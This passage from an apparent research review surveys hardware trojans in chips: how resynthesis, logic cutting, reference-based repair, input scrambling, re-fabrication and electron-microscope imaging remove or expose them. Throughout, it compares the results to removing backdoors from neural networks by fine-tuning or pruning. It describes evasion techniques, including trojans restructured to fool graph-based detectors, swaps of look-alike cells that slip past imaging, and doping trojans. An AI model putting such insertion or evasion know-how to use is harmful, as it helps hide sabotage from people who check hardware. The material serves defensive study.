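The cipher trojan described earlier, which leaked the cipher's key only under abnormal conditions, was a satisfiability trojan. Hu and colleagues put it into a circuit for AES, a standard cipher, and ran the circuit on an FPGA, a chip whose logic users can configure after manufacture. The synthesis software that prepared the design for the chip did not remove the trojan.

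At the normal clock speed of 100 MHz, each of the 256 possible values of an output byte appeared about equally often, as it should with a good cipher. When the clock ran too fast, the chip began to make errors, as any circuit eventually does. The first errors were scattered and revealed nothing useful. But within a certain range of abnormal speeds, the most frequent value of each of the 16 output bytes was the corresponding byte of the secret key, so the whole key could be read from the output statistics. Hu and colleagues changed the key and got the same result.

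The trojan survived synthesis, so it counts as dormant residue. A reactivation test could easily miss such a trojan, because at still higher speeds in the experiment, the distribution of output values began to even out again. A tester who tried only one abnormal speed might see random errors and conclude that the chip was clean. Hu and colleagues suggest a possible countermeasure called frequency sweeping, an existing detection method that tests a chip at many clock speeds in turn.

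The strongest ABC setting deleted every satisfiability trojan in the benchmark circuits, but it may not have deleted the AES trojan, because that trojan relied on signals that were further apart than those used by the benchmark trojans, and its circuit had memory.

Supply voltage matters as well as clock speed. Mahmoud, Shokry and Lenders (2024) used abnormal supply voltage to activate a concealed satisfiability trojan on an FPGA shared by several cloud customers. *Design for Assurance* (2023) reports an alternative to resynthesis that detects don't-care trojans on FPGAs and disables them by reconfiguring only the parts of the chip it has confirmed as malicious.

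### Trojans that disappear by accident

Results seem very different for Trust-Hub, the public library of trojans that most researchers use to test detectors. Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, examined 83 of its designs and found that the malicious function did not survive synthesis in 36 of them.

The high removal rate came from flaws in the trojans' design, not from the software recognising malicious logic. Many of the trojans contained coding faults that let them work in simulation but made them fail once synthesised into gates. Others sent their payload to an extra output that the circuit's buyer would have no reason to connect. Routine optimisation deletes logic that leads only to an unconnected output, because that logic cannot affect anything. An attacker who tested the trojan after synthesis would have noticed either problem.

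One of the faulty designs, AES-T800, was specified to leak the key of an AES circuit after a particular sequence of four inputs. In simulation it waited for the sequence. After synthesis, the trigger signal switched on as soon as the circuit left its reset state, and the leaking circuit ran without waiting for the inputs. Krieg counts this trojan among those that did not persist, because its specified trigger behaviour was gone. On the scale used here, it would be active residue if someone connected the extra output, because the payload runs without the trigger. The case supports the prediction that trigger and payload need not survive or fail together. A test that only checked whether the original trigger still mattered would have recorded the trojan as successfully removed.

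Trust-Hub includes a group of netlists in which an automatic method had attached trojan triggers to rarely active signals. Krieg used a solver to look for inputs that would activate these triggers, and in almost all cases there were none. Many of these trojans therefore had triggers that accidentally could never occur, much like the ones Hu and colleagues built deliberately for the don't-care experiments. Synthesis could have deleted them as redundant, but nearly all of the netlists are marked as surviving. The test was fairly lenient, because Krieg counted a trojan as persistent if it survived the first stage of synthesis and did not map it to a particular chip technology.

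Only three of the 83 designs passed all of Krieg's checks, which also covered whether the trojan worked as specified, did real harm and stayed hidden. An experiment that counted how many Trust-Hub trojans disappeared after resynthesis would therefore mean little unless it first confirmed that each trojan worked as a circuit of gates.

### Harder or easier to find?

Even when resynthesis leaves a trojan's function intact, it can change how the trojan looks, making it easier or harder for an inspector to find. Experiments have found both effects.

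Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues (2024), in *The Seeker's Dilemma*, took eight benchmark circuits, inserted 100 trojans into each and rebuilt the infected circuits in 18 ways that preserved their function. They then tested a graph neural network, a detector that treats gates and wires as a graph and learns which structures suggest a trojan. It flagged nearly 100% of the infected circuits before the rebuilding and between 0% and 80% afterwards, depending on the circuit and the type of rebuilding.

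Rebuilding did not affect detectors based on testing, as the theory predicts. These detectors apply inputs and compare the circuit's outputs with those of a trusted reference design, and rebuilding changes neither set of outputs.

The drop in the graph detector's performance is harder to interpret. Its training set contained only 37 circuits, none of them rebuilt. When Sarihi and colleagues added 16 clean circuits to it, the detector became much more likely to label circuits clean, and its detection rates fell to between 0% and 20%. Because 16 extra examples made that much difference, the detector had probably learned superficial features. The experiment shows that rebuilding can defeat a weak detector, but not that it hides a trojan from every structural inspection.

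Trojans may be even harder to detect in large designs. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) describes a benchmark of large netlists, made by applying function-preserving changes that imitate the structure of stealthy trojans. Leading graph-learning detectors failed on this benchmark.

The best evidence that a trojan's structure can remain recognisable after synthesis comes from a 2025 contest organised by the design-software company Cadence. Contestants received netlists synthesised from code and had to identify which ones contained one of ten known types of trojan, and which gates belonged to it. In *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026) wrote a set of rules by hand, nearly one for each type, and ran them on the contest's 60 hidden test netlists. This task is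 usually measured by the F1 score, which is 1 if a method marks all of the trojan's gates and no others. On the 40 infected netlists, the rules averaged 0.957 and the top five teams averaged 0.886. A BERT-type language model that the same researchers trained on the contest's 30 public netlists scored 0.254.

The rules also classified 19 of the 20 clean netlists (95%) correctly, while the top five teams averaged 70%. Every team also misclassified the one clean netlist that the rules got wrong.

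These results are compatible with the failures of the graph detectors, because the rules had a large advantage. Nader Tehrani and colleagues had the code of all ten trojan types and could work out what each would look like as gates, which a defender facing an unknown trojan could not do. The contest also covered only the step from code to netlist, with its own synthesis settings and component libraries. Several of the rules rely on related wires having related names, which resynthesising the netlist might not preserve. The contest does show that a trojan can remain recognisable after optimisation. The trojan in the four-input circuit described earlier did not, but it was a single changed output. The contest's trojans included chains of storage elements and comparisons with fixed values, which are larger and more distinctive.

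Resynthesis can make inserted logic easier to find. Hu and colleagues observed that a tool sometimes simplified their trojan without deleting it, leaving a control signal that never changed, which an existing detection method is designed to flag.

The study of logic locking by Almeida and colleagues is a larger example. Logic locking protects a design from piracy by adding gates that make the circuit work properly only when it receives a secret key. The researchers tested whether resynthesising a locked circuit in many ways would expose the added logic. They ran an existing program that guesses key bits from the circuit's structure, first on the original netlists and then on all the rebuilt versions, and combined its guesses by majority vote.

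For one locking scheme, tested on five circuits with 256 key bits in total, the original netlists yielded 129 bits and the rebuilt ones 250, all correct. The rebuilt versions that revealed the most were generally those in which a strict timing target was hard to meet, so the software had restructured the logic most heavily. For the other three schemes, the original netlists yielded nothing. The rebuilt versions yielded guesses for nearly every bit, but only about 57% were right, which isn't much better than chance.

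A defender might hope to expose a trojan in the same way, by rebuilding the suspect netlist hundreds of times and looking for logic that behaves oddly under optimisation. The lock is easier to expose, however, because its key inputs are identifiable in the netlist and the program can target them, while a trojan's inputs are unlabelled. Exposing the lock also did not remove it. Almeida and colleagues ran a separate attack, which depends on the lock's function, against 541 rebuilt versions of one circuit, and it did not succeed on any of them within its two-day limit.

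### Fewer places to put a trojan

Synthesis may be more useful before an attack than after one. Attackers often build triggers from rare signals, which are almost always 0 or almost always 1, because several of them will hardly ever take their unusual values at once during testing. Synthesis that leaves fewer rare signals in a circuit would therefore give attackers fewer ways to build a trigger.

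Meng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *RareLS*, designed a synthesis method to reduce the number of rare signals in a circuit. It rewrites the logic to need fewer of them and packs many of those that remain inside larger gates, where they no longer appear as separate wires in the netlist. A signal counted as rare if it had one of its two values less than 10% of the time. On average over 15 circuits, the method removed 63.4% of rare signals and increased area by 4.0%, delay by 1.9% and power by 6.2%.

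The number of usable triggers fell faster than the number of rare signals. A trigger made from three rare signals works only if all three can take their rare values at once. In eight circuits, the number of such combinations dropped by an average of 92.94%. The circuit c499 went from 56 rare signals and 56 usable combinations to 32 rare signals and no usable combinations. The method also made testing easier. In the circuit c7552, the number of test inputs a defender needed to cover a sample of possible ten-signal triggers fell from 9,896 to 64. Across all the circuits tested, the number of test inputs fell by more than 80% on average.

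These gains apply to trojans that somebody inserts later. The method preserves the circuit's function, so if the netlist already contains a working trojan, the new netlist will too. The shorter tests wouldn't help much against it, since the inputs that trigger it are as rare as before. The method might even make such a trojan harder to spot. A trigger signal is itself a rare signal, so the software could pack it into a larger gate, hiding it from an inspector who checks the wires for rare activity. This remains untested, because Meng and colleagues measured how many triggers an attacker could still build.

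## Experiments on cutting suspect logic out of a circuit

Resynthesis must preserve a circuit's function, including any working trojan. A defender who lets the function change can instead delete or scramble any logic that looks suspicious, test the altered circuit, and keep the change if it passes. Fine-tuning is more like this than like resynthesis, because it can also change a network in any way that keeps its answers on clean examples right.

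Fine-tuning leaves silent neurons unchanged, though, whereas a gate that no test exercises is the easiest kind to cut, because deleting it cannot make the circuit fail a test. In that respect, cutting logic is more like pruning neurons, and its success is better evidence that pruning would remove a backdoor than that fine-tuning alone would.

### Delete, test, keep or undo

Hamlet and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran the most detailed experiments of this kind. They considered a firm that has only the vendor's netlist and so can check the circuit only by testing it. But if the tests are the only definition of correct behaviour, every circuit that passes them is as good as the vendor's, and some of those circuits have no trojan.

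To decide where to cut, the researchers trained a neural network to label each wire in a netlist as suspect or benign from its position in the circuit, such as how many connections it had and how central it was. They trained it mostly on trojaned versions of a serial-port controller, a circuit of a few hundred gates, and tested it on 21 trojaned versions of an AES cipher circuit, one of which had 298,323 gates. Both sets came from Trust-Hub. The classifier flagged many harmless wires, but the researchers still had to try only about 7% to 12% as many wires as they would have by picking at random.

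The researchers changed the suspect wires one at a time. In one set of experiments they deleted each wire, and in another they randomised the logic that feeds it by adding, swapping or conditionally inverting gates. After each change, they ran 2,000 or 10,000 encryptions with known answers and undid the change if any answer was wrong. At the end they ran 100,000 new encryptions to check the cipher, then supplied the trigger to check the trojan.

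Each method disabled 17 of the 21 trojans, but not the same 17.

| Trojan | After deletion | After randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| AES-T200, AES-T1000 | No wires removed, trojan intact | Trojan intact |
| AES-T1100 | Trigger gone, payload active | Disabled |
| AES-T1200 | Most of the trigger gone, payload active | Disabled |
| AES-T300, AES-T1800 | Disabled | Payload altered but still achieves its aim |
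| The other 15 | Disabled | Disabled |

AES-T1100 is the most worrying case. According to *Design for Assurance*, which used the same benchmark, this trojan leaks the cipher's key through the chip's power consumption after a particular sequence of inputs. Deletion removed the trigger but left the payload active, so the owner was arguably worse off. The encryption tests could not catch this because they compare only the encrypted output, which the leak doesn't change. Every circuit produced by deletion, including the four with working payloads, passed all 100,000 later tests.

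On the scale used here, AES-T1100 has active residue. This fits the prediction that the trigger and payload can be removed separately, although the prediction for networks was that the trigger detector would remain.

The 81% success rate probably overstates how well the method works. The classifier's training and test trojans came from the same library, and Krieg later found that many of that library's trojans, including AES-T800, do not work as specified after synthesis. Some of the 17 may therefore have been easy to disable. *Targeted modification of hardware trojans*, the Sandia team's journal article, describes the approach as suitable for any digital circuit, but AES is a convenient test case because an error inside it usually spreads to many output bits, which makes damage easy to notice. A processor has far more logic that matters only in rare situations, so damage there could be harder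 to detect.

### The price of randomising

Unlike deletion, randomisation damaged the cipher. When the researchers used 2,000 tests after each change, the average circuit got 330 of the 100,000 later encryptions wrong. With 10,000 tests, it got 98 wrong. A simple calculation shows why the number of tests matters. A change that makes the circuit wrong on a share p of inputs passes N random tests with probability

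$$(1-p)^N.$$

If the change corrupts one encryption in 1,000, it has a 13.5% chance of passing 2,000 tests but only about a 0.005% chance of passing 10,000. More tests are therefore better at catching damage to the cipher, but a change that only disables the trojan would probably still pass, because neither test set is likely to contain the trigger.

Hamlet and colleagues don't explain why deletion was so much cleaner. One plausible reason is that deleting a wire the cipher needs spoils nearly every encryption, so the first few tests catch it, whereas randomised logic may fail only on unusual inputs.

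After randomisation, AES-T200 and AES-T1000 produced errors but kept their trojans. This only partly fits the prediction that stronger rewriting removes more and risks more damage, because randomising carried more risk than deleting here but disabled no more trojans.

The method can produce several different versions of the same circuit, which is its advantage. The researchers repeated the whole process three times for each trojan, including training the classifier, and combined the three circuits by majority vote. Voting cut average failures from 330 to 19 with 2,000 tests, and from 98 to 4 with 10,000. With 10,000 tests, eleven of the 21 circuits had no failures, while AES-T800 had 35. Voting helped less than it could have because the versions tended to fail on the same inputs. If errors had been independent and equally common in every circuit, the average of 19 would have been about three.

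Voting needs three copies of the circuit and may not stop a leak through power consumption. The voter compares only the outputs, and the power used by the three copies adds up.

### Moving the trigger

Undoing every change that fails a test can accidentally restore a trojan. Hamlet and colleagues describe a trojan that activates when four signals are all 1, one combination in 16. The gates combine the signals in two pairs, and a final AND gate joins the results. If randomisation turns that last gate into an OR, the trojan activates when both signals in either pair are 1, which happens in 7 combinations in 16. It then corrupts the output during testing, so the test fails and the software restores the original trigger.

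The researchers therefore tried a more careful change on comparators, circuits that check whether some signals equal a particular value. Many triggers contain one. In AES-T500, they searched the rarely active signals for comparators and altered each one to respond to a different value, without making that value any more common. They found 91 candidates. All 91 changes passed the tests, and 24 disrupted all or part of the trojan's five-stage trigger.

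The other 67 changes did not affect the trigger. They also passed the tests, so passing did not show that a change had affected the trojan. The researchers could tell which changes had worked only because they already knew the trigger and could apply it.

A trojan altered this way is also still complete. The attacker's original input no longer triggers it, but some other input presumably would, so the method deliberately creates dormant residue. The practical risk may be small if the attacker never learns how the comparator changed.

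Another experiment at Sandia did not depend on testing to protect the cipher, because it targeted gates with no path to any of the circuit's outputs. Changing these gates cannot alter the encrypted result. A trojan that leaks a key through power consumption can consist entirely of such gates. When the researchers randomised the logic around them in one AES circuit, the original trigger stopped working and the leaking register no longer held the key. Randomising the logic around 10% of the gates was enough to disrupt the trojan, and it increased area by about 0.1% on average. But *Design for Assurance* notes that ordinary synthesis already deletes some trojans of this type, and the method cannot be used on a payload that affects an output.

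### A processor that can replace what it loses

Deleting logic because no test used it will eventually remove something useful. Waksman (2014), in *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources*, gives the example of the circuit that handles division by zero. Like a trojan, it is rarely active, so a detector that looks for rarely active logic would probably flag both.

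In *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010) accepted that such mistakes would happen and designed a processor that could recover from them. Their system, BlueChip, looks for pairs of connected signals that were equal throughout the tests. In the simplest trojan from the start of this comparison, P′ = P ⊕ (T₁ ∧ T₂), P′ equals P throughout the tests if T₁ and T₂ are never both 1. BlueChip then replaces the gates between P and P′ with a wire.

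BlueChip also adds a circuit that compares the value on the new wire with what the old logic would have produced. If they differ, the processor stops before saving the result and passes the current instruction to a program. This program works out the correct result from the published instruction-set specification, using other instructions where it can. For example, it replaces an OR with a series of XOR and NAND operations. If BlueChip has cut something useful, the processor runs a little slower but still gets the right answer.

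Hicks and colleagues tested BlueChip against three trojans they built into a version of the Leon3 processor running Linux. One gave an ordinary program full control of the processor, one gave access to protected memory, and one was the first stage of an attack that runs hidden code. BlueChip stopped all three but recovered fully from only two.

The memory trojan kept its internal state when the processor tried to clear it, so the hardware called the recovery program repeatedly and the system made no progress. The attacker could no longer reach protected memory but could still freeze the machine. This counts as active residue on the scale used here, because the original trigger still did harm. Hicks and colleagues expected a more thorough reset to fix this.

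Most of the logic that BlueChip flagged was harmless. For the trojan that took control of the processor, BlueChip started with 3,046 suspicious pairs before testing. The processor's own test suite cut this to 103, the official compatibility tests to 87, and the researchers' extra tests to 39. Only one of the 39 belonged to the trojan. The false alarms had little effect on speed, with an average slowdown of about 1.4% from the added hardware and 0.3% from the recovery program.

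The weak point is the rule for choosing which logic to cut. Sturton, Hicks and colleagues (2011) showed in *Defeating UCI* that an attacker can evade this rule. They argued that any similar rule that relies only on tests to define correct behaviour will run into difficulty.

### Repair against a trusted reference

A defender with a trusted reference design can compare the suspect netlist with it instead of inferring from tests which behaviour is wrong. *To Detect, Locate, and Mask Hardware Trojans in Digital Circuits* (Wei, 2016) presented a method that finds where the two differ and patches the netlist until they agree.

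Suppose f is an output of the suspect circuit and g is the same output of the reference. The inputs that need repair are those for which

$$\text{diff}(X) = f(X) \oplus g(X)$$

equals 1. The software then looks for an internal signal r through which to make the repair. Changing r helps only on inputs where it affects the output, which are those for which

$$\text{care}(X) = f(X)\big|_{r=0} \oplus f(X)\big|_{r=1}$$

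equals 1. If both expressions are 1, the patch has to flip r. If only the second is 1, flipping r would spoil a correct output. If the second is 0, the value of r doesn't matter for this output, and the software can choose whichever makes the patch smaller. This is an observability don't-care, used here for repair.

In the four-input circuit described earlier, the suspect netlist and the reference differ only on input 1011. If r is the circuit's output, the patch flips r on 1011 and leaves it unchanged on the other 15 inputs. Real circuits are harder to patch because one signal may affect many outputs, so a patch that repairs one output can break another. Wei's software alternates between a strategy that avoids making neighbouring outputs worse and one that concentrates on a single output.

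Comparing the circuits can take too long. Wei estimates that a standard solver would need more than 10¹⁰ centuries to show that two differently built 32-bit multipliers are equivalent. Wei's method first recognises the arithmetic in each circuit and finishes in seconds. It solved 116 of the 120 cases in a 2014 contest where most teams solved fewer than half. In an earlier contest on updating netlists after a design change, the method's patches were 61% of the size of the winner's. These results are for general circuit comparison and repair, and Wei gives no removal rate for trojans.

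If the final comparison succeeds, the logic of the patched netlist matches the reference for every input. This is a much stronger guarantee than passing 100,000 tests, and it supports the prediction that a trusted reference makes removal more complete. But the guarantee applies only to the behavior being compared. Comparing encrypted outputs would miss both the power leak in AES-T1100 and the don't-care trojan that leaks a key at abnormal clock speeds.

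### Rewriting a lookup table

Programmable chips store logic in lookup tables, each of which lists an output for every combination of a few inputs. The reconfiguration method in *Design for Assurance* simulates the design on random inputs and records which table entries the circuit uses. A solver then checks whether any input can reach the unused entries. If one can, that input may be the trigger.

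The repair flips the unused entries and leaves the rest unchanged. In the paper's example, the circuit never uses the top four entries of a 16-entry table. If those four are 1010, they become 0101. After the flip, a trigger signal that would have switched from 0 to 1 stays at 0.

The method detected all 27 trojans in the paper's tests, including three that use don't-care conditions. The repair demonstration used only one of them, AES-T1000, which neither of the Sandia methods had affected. After 400 clock cycles, the trigger was the only signal in the circuit's top-level module that had never changed. The solver worked backwards from it and recovered the 128-bit input that activates it. Before the repair, that input made the circuit leak the key. Afterwards, the trigger stayed at 0, nothing leaked and the encrypted output was unchanged.

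AES-T1000 was evidently not hard to disable once someone knew where to cut. The cut doesn't change the encrypted output, so it would have passed the Sandia tests. The classifier had therefore probably failed to flag the right wire.

The evidence is weaker for the don't-care trojans. Flipping an entry inverts the output stored there, but an inverted output can still depend on a secret key. It would take a separate test under abnormal conditions to show whether the repair stops those trojans from leaking. According to the paper, the method could also miss a trojan whose trigger signals feed entirely different tables.

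### Finding without removing

Most recent work finds the trojan but doesn't remove it. Entrants in the 2025 contest where Nader Tehrani and colleagues tested their rules had to identify the trojan's gates but not repair the netlist. *TrojanLoC* uses language models trained on hardware code to identify a trojan's lines, with a data set of more than 17,000 designs. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a language model to remove a trojan.

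Locating trojans more accurately would help with cases like AES-T1000, but attackers can also target the classifiers used to find them. The survey *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) describes a system that restructures trojans until they evade graph-based classifiers, with a success rate of 83%. A method that cuts only the logic such a classifier flags would leave those trojans in the circuit.

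### Keeping the trojan from seeing its trigger

Waksman's thesis describes disturbing the signals that enter a suspect block so that the trigger never arrives in the form that activates the trojan. This approach, which builds on work that Waksman and Sethumadhavan published in 2011, doesn't require finding the trojan.

To stop a trojan that counts clock cycles from triggering, the chip regularly cuts power to the block and restarts it. Suppose the trojan waits for 2⁴⁰ cycles, or about 18 minutes at a billion cycles a second. If engineers have tested the block for 10⁷ cycles without seeing a fault, the chip can restart it before it has run that long, which resets the counter each time. The chip saves any data the block needs before each restart and restores it afterwards.

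The chip scrambles inputs to guard against a trojan triggered by one particular value. This is easy for a block that only stores or moves data, because the chip can combine each value with a random number on the way in and reverse this on the way out. A block that calculates needs scrambling that can be undone after the calculation. If the block squares numbers, for example, the chip can multiply the input x by a random number y, let the block compute (xy)², and divide the result by y². Many other calculations have no such low-overhead method.

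If the trigger is a sequence of inputs, the chip changes their order where this is harmless or inserts dummy operations between them. A sequence of 50 memory operations has so many possible orders that the one that sets off the trojan is very unlikely to occur by chance.

These protections leave the trojan in the block, dormant but unchanged. It could work again if the protective circuits failed or the attacker found a trigger they did not cover, such as a counter stored in memory that keeps its contents without power, which would survive every restart. Waksman considers such a counter impractical in most blocks because this kind of memory is hard to add unnoticed, but some security chips already contain it.

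## What making the chip again changes, and what imaging can find

Resynthesis and cutting out suspect logic both edit the design file. If a factory added the trojan, that file is clean and the trojan exists only in the silicon. Nobody can edit the silicon, so the owner has to make new chips.

Making the chip again at a second factory removes whatever the first factory changed but copies anything already in the layout, so the new chip is free of trojans only if the layout is clean and the second factory adds none.

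The result also depends on which copy of the layout the second foundry receives. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* describes attackers who alter the file on its way to the first foundry or in that foundry's storage, which an employee with access could do alone. The change disappears if the second foundry works from a fresh copy sent by the design house, but not if it works from the copy the first foundry returned.

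Resynthesising the design and sending the new layout to the same factory would be cheaper, but it might not stop an attacker there. In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2021) added trojans to the finished layout of a chip with four cipher circuits. Each trojan leaked its circuit's key through power consumption. The insertion took a little over an hour, and the trojans worked in every chip they tested. Fabrication usually takes about three months, according to *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019), so repeating the attack would add little time.

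### Changes that a netlist does not show

Factories dope silicon by adding small amounts of other elements to control how it conducts. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) showed that changing the type of doping in a few transistors can make a gate give the same output whatever its input, without adding any transistors or wires.

They applied this to a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator should produce 128-bit numbers that nobody can guess, but the trojan left only as many unpredictable bits as the attacker chose. With 32 unpredictable bits, for example, an attacker would face about four billion possibilities instead of 3.4 × 10³⁸. The generator still passed its built-in self-test, and its output passed a standard set of statistical tests for randomness.

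Printing the original layout again at an honest factory would remove the trojan if the factory makes new masks. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) points out that a malicious factory could make the doping change in the masks, and then every chip printed from those masks would have the trojan.

Doping trojans can only alter existing gates, which makes it hard to give them an elaborate trigger. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a trojan that has a rare trigger but is still small enough to fit into the free space of a finished layout. Its analog trigger responds to a gradual build-up of electrical charge and takes up as little room as one gate, while a digital counter would have needed hundreds of gates. The payload gave an ordinary program full control of an open-source processor. The researchers had the processor fabricated and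 found that the attack worked on real chips, and that a varied set of ordinary programs did not trigger it.

Software that checks netlists treats every signal as 0 or 1, so it cannot fully represent such a trigger. Whether making the chip again removes the trojan depends on when the attacker added it. Yang and colleagues focused on attacks at the factory, but they note that someone could also add the trojan while preparing the layout. A second factory would then copy it, and the owner would need a new layout drawn from the clean netlist.

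A trojan can also be made by removing part of a circuit. Ibn Ziad and Sethumadhavan, in *Subtractive Hardware Trojans*, proposed removing a single wire so that the circuit gives wrong outputs for a few rare inputs. Manufacturers typically aim for tests that cover about 99% of possible faults, because covering the rest costs disproportionately more. The researchers simulated two sets of benchmark circuits but did not make a chip. In the simulations, a subtractive trojan was possible whenever test coverage was incomplete, and larger circuits were more vulnerable.

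A missing wire also looks like an ordinary manufacturing defect. Polian and colleagues argue that foundries have strong reasons not to insert trojans, because foundries are few and cannot easily relocate, and a customer could hold one responsible. That deterrent is weaker if the foundry can plausibly blame an accident.

The original netlist and layout still contain the wire, so a chip made from either will have it. But specialist firms can also recover a full netlist from a finished chip, as Meade, Jin and colleagues describe in *Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering for Hardware Security*. If that chip lacks the wire, the recovered netlist will lack it too, and a faithful resynthesis will preserve the fault.

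The table shows what each kind of rebuilding should do to a trojan, based on where the trojan enters. Both columns assume new masks and an honest factory.

| Trojan | Original layout printed again | New layout drawn from the original netlist |
|---|---|---|
| Doping changed at the factory | Removed | Removed |
| Wire removed at the factory | Removed | Removed |
| Analog trigger added at the factory | Removed | Removed |
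| Analog trigger added to the layout | Copied | Removed |
| Trojan logic in the netlist | Copied | Copied |

The case in the second column may be more common in practice. A layout is made of standard cells, which are ready-made gates from a library, and each library is usually specific to one foundry's process. Changing foundries therefore often requires a new layout anyway.

Replacing the factory deals with only one of the attackers. Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, rate the threat of trojan insertion at 10 when attackers at every relevant stage cooperate. The rating falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. These numbers are rankings based on judgement. They attribute the difference partly to the manufacturer having to insert extra hardware, which makes the trojan easier to detect. But altering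 the doping or leaving out a wire requires no extra hardware, so the rating may understate the threat from factories.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

Before paying for a second fabrication, an owner would want to know whether the first factory changed anything. The most direct way to check is to photograph the silicon and compare it with the layout.

Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this on four real chips from four technology generations, named after the size of their smallest features: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). The researchers couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so one team altered the layout files instead. Each chip differed from its file in ten places, as if a factory had tampered with it. Four places on the chip had a logic cell where the file showed only filler, and the other six had a different logic cell from the one in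 the file. A second team had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

The second team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layers with an electron microscope. This took 23 to 53 hours per chip, for an area of one or two square millimetres. The composite image of the 65 nm chip consists of 4,225 pictures, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. Software then lined up the pictures with the layout and checked each cell, which took another two to five hours.

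The team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 added cells. The three it missed were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The software also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for a person to check by hand. Dust or debris caused 161 of them.

The perfect score on added cells is encouraging for finding trojans like A2, which also occupy free space in the layout. But the added cells in this test were ordinary logic that nobody had tried to disguise. A missing wire would be harder to find this way, because most wiring is in higher layers that the images did not show.

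### Gates that look the same

The first team chose its replacements at random, but a knowledgeable attacker would pick cells that look alike. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* reanalyses the same pictures to count such cells. Each cell shows a pattern of bright dots called vias, vertical connections to the wiring above. The researchers averaged up to 50 copies of each type of cell to suppress noise, then scored pairs by the share of via positions that matched. Two versions of an OR gate, for instance, matched in 12 of 16 positions, a score of 0.75.

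Most pairs of cells with different functions were easy to tell apart. But five pairs in the 28 nm library had identical patterns, as did one pair each in the 40 nm and 90 nm libraries. The closest pair in the 65 nm library scored 0.97. Many of the closest pairs had opposite functions, such as a gate that passes a signal unchanged and one that inverts it, so an attacker could invert a signal by swapping one for the other without moving any wires.

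Better pictures of the same kind would therefore not be enough, because the vias really are in the same places. The researchers expect the problem to get worse as chips shrink. That is plausible, but they had only one library per generation, so the 28 nm result could partly reflect the library used.

The new method found all three replacements that Puschner and colleagues had missed. The table compares the two methods on the 24 replaced cells.

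| Chip | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

Most of the false alarms on the 65 nm chip came from bright spots in the images that the software mistook for vias. The researchers recommend using the two methods together because they tend to fail for different reasons.

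The method caught every randomly chosen replacement but missed a large share of swaps between the five identical pairs of cells in the 28 nm library, which an attacker could choose deliberately. To show what an attacker could do with such pairs, the researchers disabled the privilege check in a processor design by swapping two cells in a 28 nm version and three in a 65 nm version. They confirmed the effect in simulation but did not fabricate either design. This trojan has no trigger, so any program that tried a forbidden operation would expose it. A version with a rare trigger would need many more swaps.

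One defence is to have the synthesis software avoid specified cells. Excluding the nine types in the five identical pairs worsened the 28 nm design's area by only 0.013%, its timing by 0.047% and its power by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert an excluded cell, but it would no longer resemble anything in the design. An owner who is going to make the chip again could therefore resynthesise it without these cells first. This would do nothing for the old chips, but it would make tampering at the second factory easier to see.

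### What a matching picture leaves open

Sugawara and colleagues showed that this kind of inspection can detect doping trojans, which Becker and colleagues had expected to escape it altogether. Sugawara's group made a 180 nm test chip with ten copies each of ten configurations of cells that hide a circuit's function from copiers by the same principle as the trojan. An optical microscope could barely distinguish the types of doping, but an electron microscope distinguished all four combinations of doping and surrounding silicon.

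Telling all four combinations apart takes four times the magnification, and so up to 16 times as many pictures. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that one AES cipher circuit would need 77 pictures at the lower magnification, which implies up to about 1,230 at the higher one. Modern chips contain far more logic than one AES circuit, and their features are much smaller. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* predicts that good doping pictures of a whole chip will be expensive and hard to obtain.

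Even a perfect match between chip and layout shows only that the factory followed the layout, which Puschner and colleagues explicitly assume is free of trojans. Meade and colleagues note that someone who buys finished chips usually can't make this comparison because they don't have a trusted design.

The inspection also destroys the chip, so it can only cover a sample. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that a foundry might put a trojan into only part of a batch. Suppose 10 chips in a batch of 100 contain one and an inspector destroys five at random. The chance that all five are clean is

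$$\frac{90 \cdot 89 \cdot 88 \cdot 87 \cdot 86}{100 \cdot 99 \cdot 98 \cdot 97 \cdot 96} \approx 0.58,$$

so the inspector would more often than not approve a batch in which one chip in ten has a trojan. Methods that leave the chip intact could in principle check every one. At present, though, X-ray imaging with enough detail requires a particle accelerator, and infrared imaging shows less detail.

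### No test of a second fabrication

None of the studies reviewed here removed a trojan, fabricated the chip again and then tested it for leftovers. Puschner and colleagues altered files rather than chips. Perez and Pagliarini, like the A2 researchers, made chips with trojans to show that the trojans worked. The claim that a second fabrication removes a trojan inserted at the factory therefore rests on reasoning about where trojans enter.

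That reasoning is fairly strong. The new chip is made from a file, and possibly a set of masks, but contains no material from the old chip, so a change that exists only in the old silicon cannot reach the new one. It is less certain that the layout is clean and the second factory honest, and an experiment in which researchers controlled both would not settle that for an ordinary customer.

Even if a test showed that re-fabrication removes trojans, it would be poor evidence that fine-tuning removes backdoors, because fine-tuning starts from the suspect weights rather than building a new network. The doping trojans do fit the prediction that changes below the level being rewritten survive, since the owner can remove them only by repeating fabrication, the step at which they were introduced.

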